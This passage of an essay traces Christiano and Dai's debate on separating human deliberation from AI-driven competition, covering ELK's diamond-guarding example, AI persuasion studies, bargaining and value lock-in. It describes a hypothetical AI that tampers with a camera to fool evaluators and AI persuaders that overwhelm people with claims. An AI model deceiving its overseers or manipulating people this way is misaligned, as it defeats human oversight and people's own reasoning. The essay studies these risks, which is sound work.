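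He also insisted that Dai was combining two problems. One was that people need better philosophy to make good decisions in the short term, for instance about animal suffering. The other was that handing civilisation over to AI systems might permanently distort society's values, which Christiano thought was the largest existential risk "by a fair margin". He described a very similar catastrophe in 2021. Dai thought the two problems were less separate, because people who hold mistaken views with great confidence could cause a disaster even if their AI systems defer to them perfectly, and having power might make those people reason worse.

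In 2019 Christiano set a target, compatibility with strategy-stealing, that was as modest as his lower bar of 2016. In the AMA that began on 30 April 2021, he listed ideas he wanted to write up, including why it is good to "decouple alignment techniques from decisions about values", a position he found surprisingly controversial. Asked about his own life after a technological singularity, he said he expected many humans to keep working out together what they want, "almost completely decoupled from productive economic activity". He wouldn't be surprised if they raised another generation simply because there was no other form of delegation they trusted more.

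*Decoupling deliberation from competition* appeared less than four weeks later. It probably grew out of these plans, though Christiano doesn't draw the connection. The post says much more than the 2016 exchange about how people harm one another's thinking, but the aim of deferring to people who are still making up their minds was already at least five years old.

His research methods had changed more. In the AMA, Christiano described a line of theoretical work that led to iterated amplification, then to a clear picture of its limits, and finally to his new project. He changed how he approached aligning AI, which doesn't imply a new view of what alignment is for. He also guessed that global catastrophes matter less, in general, than pressures that make people's collective preferences evolve in ways they wouldn't like on reflection. He expected that he would be working on those pressures if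 alignment risk were less severe.

### A chain of future selves

ARC's first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), shows how the aim fits into technical work. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by choosing plans too complicated for people to follow. People judge each plan by the camera footage the AI predicts. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can still produce footage in which the diamond looks safe. To predict that footage, the AI must somehow account for the tampering, so the problem is how to train it to report such information.

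Christiano and colleagues concentrate on "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which have a clear answer, such as "Is the diamond still there?" rather than "Is this a good future?" They think narrow questions may be enough to make powerful AI safe, because if AI can keep people safe and give them "space to grow up and become wiser", their future selves can deal with the hard questions about what they want. Christiano had proposed this arrangement for Alice seven months earlier. Here it serves a technical purpose by limiting what researchers must get an AI to tell them.

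The report sketches how narrow answers could guide decisions about the distant future. This is a form of indirect normativity, which specifies an AI's goal through a process for finding it rather than a list of values. Alice first compares two versions of herself tomorrow, one whose AI locks the door tonight and one whose AI doesn't. She asks what happens in each case, learns that one Alice has missed a meal, and delegates to the other. That Alice chooses a version of herself for the following day, and so on. The AI has to predict every choice after the first. It then predicts how much the last delegate in a very long chain likes each action the AI could take now, and chooses accordingly.

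Nobody in the chain has to judge a world far beyond their understanding. In a later example, Christiano explained that he wouldn't expect to be able to look at a person in 2030 and tell whether things were going well. He would leave that to a person in 2029, after relying on someone in 2028 to establish that 2029 was going well. Anyone in the chain can also delegate to another person or a machine they trust more than their own future self.

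Small errors could accumulate. If each day carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mistake that nobody later corrects, the chain would avoid every such mistake over thirty years only about a third of the time. Christiano and colleagues accept the danger but consider it essentially inevitable, since people already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. They don't know whether the process leads somewhere good. Their main priority is for people who change slowly and carefully to remain competitive and not become irrelevant.

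The AI needs to predict only that future people will be unhappy if they have lost their power, not what philosophy the final delegate will hold, so it should protect those people and gather flexible influence. An unaligned AI has to reason in much the same way about resources that later copies of itself will use. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope that an equally intelligent aligned AI could manage the long chain, though it would also have to learn what people mean by "safe".

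Some kinds of interference would pass every daily check. Alice might watch a ten-second advertisement and, five years later, decide to devote her life to paperclips, even though no step in her thinking looked wrong to her. To guard against this, the report suggests comparing many possible Alices who saw different advertisements, where she didn't care beforehand which one she saw. If nearly all the others think the paperclip plan is bad, the AI should give little weight to the Alice who likes it.

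Averaging would go wrong if most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad. The average Alice would then be mad, and her views should count for less than those of the unusual Alice who breathes normal air. Christiano and colleagues would therefore allow exceptions in favour of conditions like those humans have always lived in. The defence may also require an AI to answer questions about what would have happened if a hostile AI had acted differently, and they aren't sure an AI could do that.

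The chain differs from a definition Christiano proposed in 2012, which aimed to give exact computer code that, if run for an extremely long time, would calculate how good an outcome was. He later explained that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about anything so abstract, and that the code relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones. The 2021 version still uses predictions of human judgment, but Christiano wants the people in those predictions to be living ordinary lives. They are either the people the AI is actually protecting or possible people as similar to them as he could arrange.

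This creates an odd conflict of interest. Suppose a future Alice realises that her AI made a serious mistake years ago. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different action today, and she will never exist, so she may prefer to say that everything is fine. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this, though he thought many other proposals had worse versions of the problem.

ARC still hoped to train AI systems on how much people like the actions those systems propose, using elicited knowledge to fill in what the people had missed. By the time Christiano appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, ARC had also taken on more immediately practical work, working with the big AI companies to identify when models would be too unsafe to keep scaling.

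In a later discussion of the 2021 report, Christiano argued that the daily judgments needn't become harder as AI improves, because people can take their time while AI defends them. But he wasn't very confident that they would become the kind of people they would want to defer to, even if alignment weren't a concern. People's views develop through contact with others, and he acknowledged Dai's point that those others are often their competitors.

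## Persuasion, bargaining power and the benefits of competition

Alice's AI can earn money for her and protect her from Bob's army, but if she wants to learn from Bob, she has to listen to him herself. Christiano admits that persuasion often doesn't fit cleanly into either deliberation or competition. He says Dai's comments and conversations largely inspired his account of the problem.

### Learning from a rival

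Alice and Bob want different things, and they can hardly settle their differences without talking. Bob also has experience that Alice lacks and may notice mistakes in her thinking. If he holds a view she rejects, he can probably defend it better than she could because he takes it seriously. Christiano adds that contact with other people helps us become who we want to be and stay sane.

When Bob talks with Alice, he can leave out inconvenient facts, mislead her and play on her fears. Whoever becomes smarter first will be better at this, so both have a reason to hurry, even if they would rather change slowly. Alice might hand her thinking to an unaligned AI to keep up. In larger groups, people can also, for example, exploit the group's norms or capture more of its attention.

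Christiano admits that intent alignment doesn't solve this problem. Alice could ask her own AI to screen Bob's messages, but the AI would then decide which arguments she hears, and she had meant to make that kind of judgment herself until she had good reason to delegate it.

A reader of the post worried that persuasion could become powerful enough to block deliberation, because Alice wouldn't know whether Bob or his AI was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trust one another could still think together, but they couldn't pass their insights on to outsiders who distrusted them. Christiano agreed that the line between competition and deliberation doesn't seem sharp for groups.

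### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

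The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

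AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

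Earlier experiments had also found a conflict between persuasion and accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 per cent, but where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. Tailoring the conversation to the individual had a much smaller effect, adding less than half a point on average.

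These results support Christiano's fear that conversation rewards whoever can think and write fastest. They also suggest that Alice and Bob could gain something from a simple agreement to make their AI systems talk at human speed. Alice would still face a persuader about as good as a coached champion debater, but she would have more time to check what it told her.

But the effects faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A conversation of about 15 minutes with a stranger probably won't determine anyone's values. Alice and Bob might talk for decades, though, and we can't infer from the experiments what repeated persuasion would do over that time.

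### Separating and meeting again

Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They might still trade or otherwise interact, but they couldn't really learn from each other. They could instead agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such rules, or divide into communities with their own rules. Christiano thinks people may want to make these agreements early if they begin to suspect that someone is manipulating the social contract to gain power.

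Separation creates a new problem when Alice and Bob want to meet again. Bob may have decided while he was away to treat Alice as an enemy, and she has no easy way to find out. If he has, Christiano thinks it may be very hard to negotiate in good faith until technology is close to its limits. Alice and Bob could share detailed records of their time apart, or each could join a new community, built for the purpose, whose origins the other trusts. Christiano calls these approaches exotic and expects the process to be messy. He doesn't fully expect complete decoupling to be possible here, and wishes he had a better account of how to deliberate well without it.

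Dai replied that in a sane civilisation, many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, but he thought almost nobody was. If this work succeeded, he added, people might be able to avoid the worst losses without first solving "metaphilosophy", the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well.

Dai has since put more weight on metaphilosophy, and one reason he now favours a long pause is that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving it first. Hackenburg's experiments show why a narrower defence, such as a ban on lying, might not be enough. The ban would help Alice, but Bob's AI could still overwhelm her with true claims that all favour his side.

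### Bargaining before the result is known

Competition can also spoil deliberation even when everyone argues honestly. Alice and Bob want to talk slowly while their AI systems compete as fast as they can, so Alice or Bob may become vastly more powerful than the other before they have agreed on anything.

Suppose Alice and a competitor each have an even chance of ending up with nine tenths of all resources. Before they know who will win, both might promise that the winner will raise the loser's share from a tenth to a quarter. Each still expects half on average, and neither risks ending up with only a tenth. Once Alice has won, she would give up 15 per cent of all resources by making the same promise and get nothing in return. Christiano points out that they have then permanently lost the chance to agree without knowing who will win.

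The two parties could rush to a precise agreement, but that may take them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted. Christiano suggests a minimal agreement instead. For example, they could both promise to isolate themselves from the result of the competition until they have worked out something better. Or they could agree that, long after the competition ends, their AI systems will divide the resources according to a very accurate prediction of what the two would have agreed to if they had never learned who won.

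His other suggestion requires no advance agreement. Suppose Alice wins and waits until she can simulate what Bob would have done if he had won. Christiano thinks that if she does this carefully enough, she could reach a point where she doesn't know whether she won or is part of a simulation that Bob is running to decide how nice to be to her. She can then negotiate with the simulated Bob, who thinks that he is real and that she may be the simulation. Neither knows who has the power, so they can bargain much as they could have before the competition ended.

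Christiano calls these ideas "pretty weird" and says he doesn't really know how to cope with the problem, though it worries him less than persuasion does. The simulation works only if the winner is willing to give something up, since a selfish Alice could choose not to run it. The minimal agreements are probably more useful because Alice and Bob can make them while both still have something to gain, but someone has to enforce them against the winner.

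### Who would lose from decoupling

Many ways of decoupling would make it harder to persuade people by buying advertisements or shouting at them. That would hurt the rich and anyone whose position sounds best in a shouting match. Christiano expects such people to use their advantages to try to prevent decoupling while they still can.

AI gives more people a stake in whether persuasion is restricted. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns. It could also give power to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. But if the technology becomes cheap, it could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and restrictions would deprive them of that help too.

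Supporters of decoupling may also disagree about how to do it, because even if two rules both protect people from manipulation, they can disadvantage different people. A ban on political advertising would hurt a rich newcomer with an unfamiliar cause, while a missionary would lose more from a division into separate communities.

### What competition keeps in check

Christiano is also afraid of what might happen if decoupling succeeded. In the ideal case, the resources people end up with don't depend at all on how they deliberate. He gives three examples of people who would then keep resources they might normally lose:

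- Alice doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it. Normally, people who care more about future influence would outcompete her.
- Bob's community has such bad norms of reasoning that it makes constant factual errors and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its resources. Normally, people with more accurate views would outcompete it.
- Charlie is neither careful nor effective, and given enough time will build a misaligned AI or go insane. Normally, Charlie would gradually lose out to more competent people.

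Christiano is often grateful that some dysfunctional norms will probably become obsolete. He finds it "a bit scary" to imagine a world in which people can only wait for others to come to their senses.

Delegation could make this worse, because Bob's community can believe anything about economics while a competent AI runs its businesses. But competition was never a very good test of values. If the strategy-stealing assumption is roughly true, people with terrible goals can gather resources about as well as people with good ones. Bob's community might be ruined by its factual errors, but an equally deluded community that happened to be good at business would survive.

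Christiano agrees that competition isn't a robust safeguard. Careful people could get some of its benefits by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they still stood by them. But he fears that most people aren't careful enough to do this without outside pressure.

Christiano therefore hopes that people can agree to keep some "safe" forms of competition. For instance, states could compete to be great places to live instead of fighting wars. This would put some pressure on Bob's community, since its members could leave. Society could also impose temporary paternalistic restrictions and relax them once people had shown reasonably high competence. Christiano says he has no settled view on these questions but still feels comfortable with decoupling overall.

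A commenter raised the more basic question of what will motivate people to deliberate, and how their discussions will change, if AI takes over the competition for resources. In the commenter's view, people now think and argue largely to show that they are intelligent, loyal or wealthy, which helps them gain status, careers, allies and mates. We can't easily judge from the past how people would deliberate without this kind of competition, because deliberation has always involved it.

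Some of the old motive would probably remain after decoupling. Alice's AI can make her rich, but she may still want Bob's friends to admire her. Dai has since described morality as largely a status game, which people rarely discuss because admitting to it lowers their status. If he is right, people will still have a reason to argue about values, but it won't reliably lead them to better values.

### Dai's pessimism and Christiano's estimates

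Dai thought that Christiano was still not worried enough. In the comments under the 2021 post, he suggested that deliberation might have progressed this far only because of competition. He argued that our present norms of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because other societies adopted the norms to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Without that pressure, he thought, a society can slip back or drift at random, and we don't know how to prevent it. He expected more than half of the future's potential value to be lost through bad deliberation, including cases in which people fall for bad ideas and then ask their AI systems to lock them in.

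Christiano saw the optimistic and pessimistic views as differing in degree. On the optimistic view, a few people make serious mistakes and competition removes them, while on the pessimistic view nearly everyone does, and progress is possible only because competition selects the exceptions. He saw little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. He wasn't persuaded that communist China changed course only because it had failed to solve basic material problems, which would imply that a richer society might have stayed stuck. He also noted that insecure property and threats of violence seem essential to many cases of serious decline, whereas the decoupled world he had in mind would have secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone.

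Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about 10 per cent of the future's potential value to "easy" failures of deliberation, which the wisest people alive today could avoid. Competitive discipline might halve that loss. He guessed that another 10 per cent would go to "hard" failures, most of which competition wouldn't prevent.

If these guesses are right, removing competitive discipline reduces the future's value by about 5 per cent, which might be worth accepting so that people can think freely. The loss could be many times larger if Dai is right that competition made good deliberation possible.

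Dai answered that he couldn't offer direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can see the far future, but he already saw severe decline. In local policy discussions, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him were convinced that hacked voting machines had stolen the 2020 US election. One of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine.

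These examples show that intelligent people can adopt bad views quickly. They are weaker evidence about whether such views last for centuries, and they arose in a society with plenty of competition. But Dai proposed two ways norms could keep getting worse. First, people hold some beliefs partly to signal something about themselves, as they do with clothes, so ways of reasoning may drift like fashions. In the past, some groups found good norms by chance and spread them by outcompeting others, but without competition nothing may counteract the drift. Second, new technology can disrupt good norms without anyone intending it, as Dai thought cable news and social media had done. Christiano's slow communities might shut out further disruption, but Dai doubted that many people would choose to live that way, and feared that good norms already lost might never return.

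Dai also asked why Christiano seemed so sure that almost everyone would eventually come to their senses, and what would make that happen. An essayist on the EA Forum later gave a reason for doubt, describing a pastor who asks an AI how to keep his congregation faithful. The AI recommends content filters, lessons that protect children from doubt, and ways to monitor people. Some of the congregation follow its advice and keep their faith for a very long time. They may never want to find out what they would believe after more reflection.

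Despite his greater optimism, Christiano rated bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. In a December 2021 podcast interview, he told Daniel Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. This figure accounts for the chance that people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100 per cent.

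Christiano and Dai guessed these figures, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But Christiano's two guesses about deliberation add up to 20 per cent, at least as much as he expected to lose through misalignment. He told Filan that, apart from alignment, he was most scared that humanity's thinking about what it wants could go wrong. If it did, people would still be happy with their conclusions, and nobody outside would be there to tell them to try again.

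Dai remains pessimistic. He is reluctant to give a number, but says his pessimism is similar to that of MacAskill, who has put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. Dai worries that AI will learn to persuade people faster than it learns philosophy, because philosophy offers little of the quick and easy feedback that AI training needs. He also sees little hope in arranging public debate so that the best arguments win, since people disagree strongly about which arguments are best. But he has acknowledged that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

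### Lock-in and binding commitments

Christiano thought the "easy" failures would come mainly from people's ability to lock in a view before thinking about it enough. He called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He thought dictatorship was only a small part of the risk, and he wasn't sure that a totalitarian society would be worse in this respect than a global democracy. If he were to intervene, he would most likely restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

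Until now, death and forgetting have made such commitments hard to keep. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve a detailed set of values perfectly. People could then build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant government could do this. The government would train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control over the police and army, and keep copies of it in several places. As later systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they were still loyal. Individuals might be able to do something similar to their own minds. For example, a religious zealot could choose to become so certain of a faith that no evidence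 could change their mind.

Christiano's restrictions could forbid both of these, but they wouldn't stop the pastor's congregation, whose members can decide every day to leave the filters on without ever having to bind themselves to anything.

The restrictions also conflict with his other proposals. Without a binding agreement, Alice and Bob can't trust each other to avoid manipulation or to share resources after one of them wins. But an AI that can enforce Alice's promise to share can also enforce a promise never to reconsider her religion. Society would have to decide which promises to enforce, and people who benefit from a particular promise would try to influence the decision.

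Temporary commitments might avoid some of this difficulty. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes short periods of reflection that people can extend if they need more time. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for a month, then extend the pause for another month. Or a worldwide convention might adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. Alice and Bob could renew their agreement against manipulation every year, as long as neither had become powerful enough to do without it.

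MacAskill also describes how temporary power can become permanent. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the forty after that. A commenter thought MacAskill's own proposal might have the same result, with each temporary constitution lasting longer than the one before.
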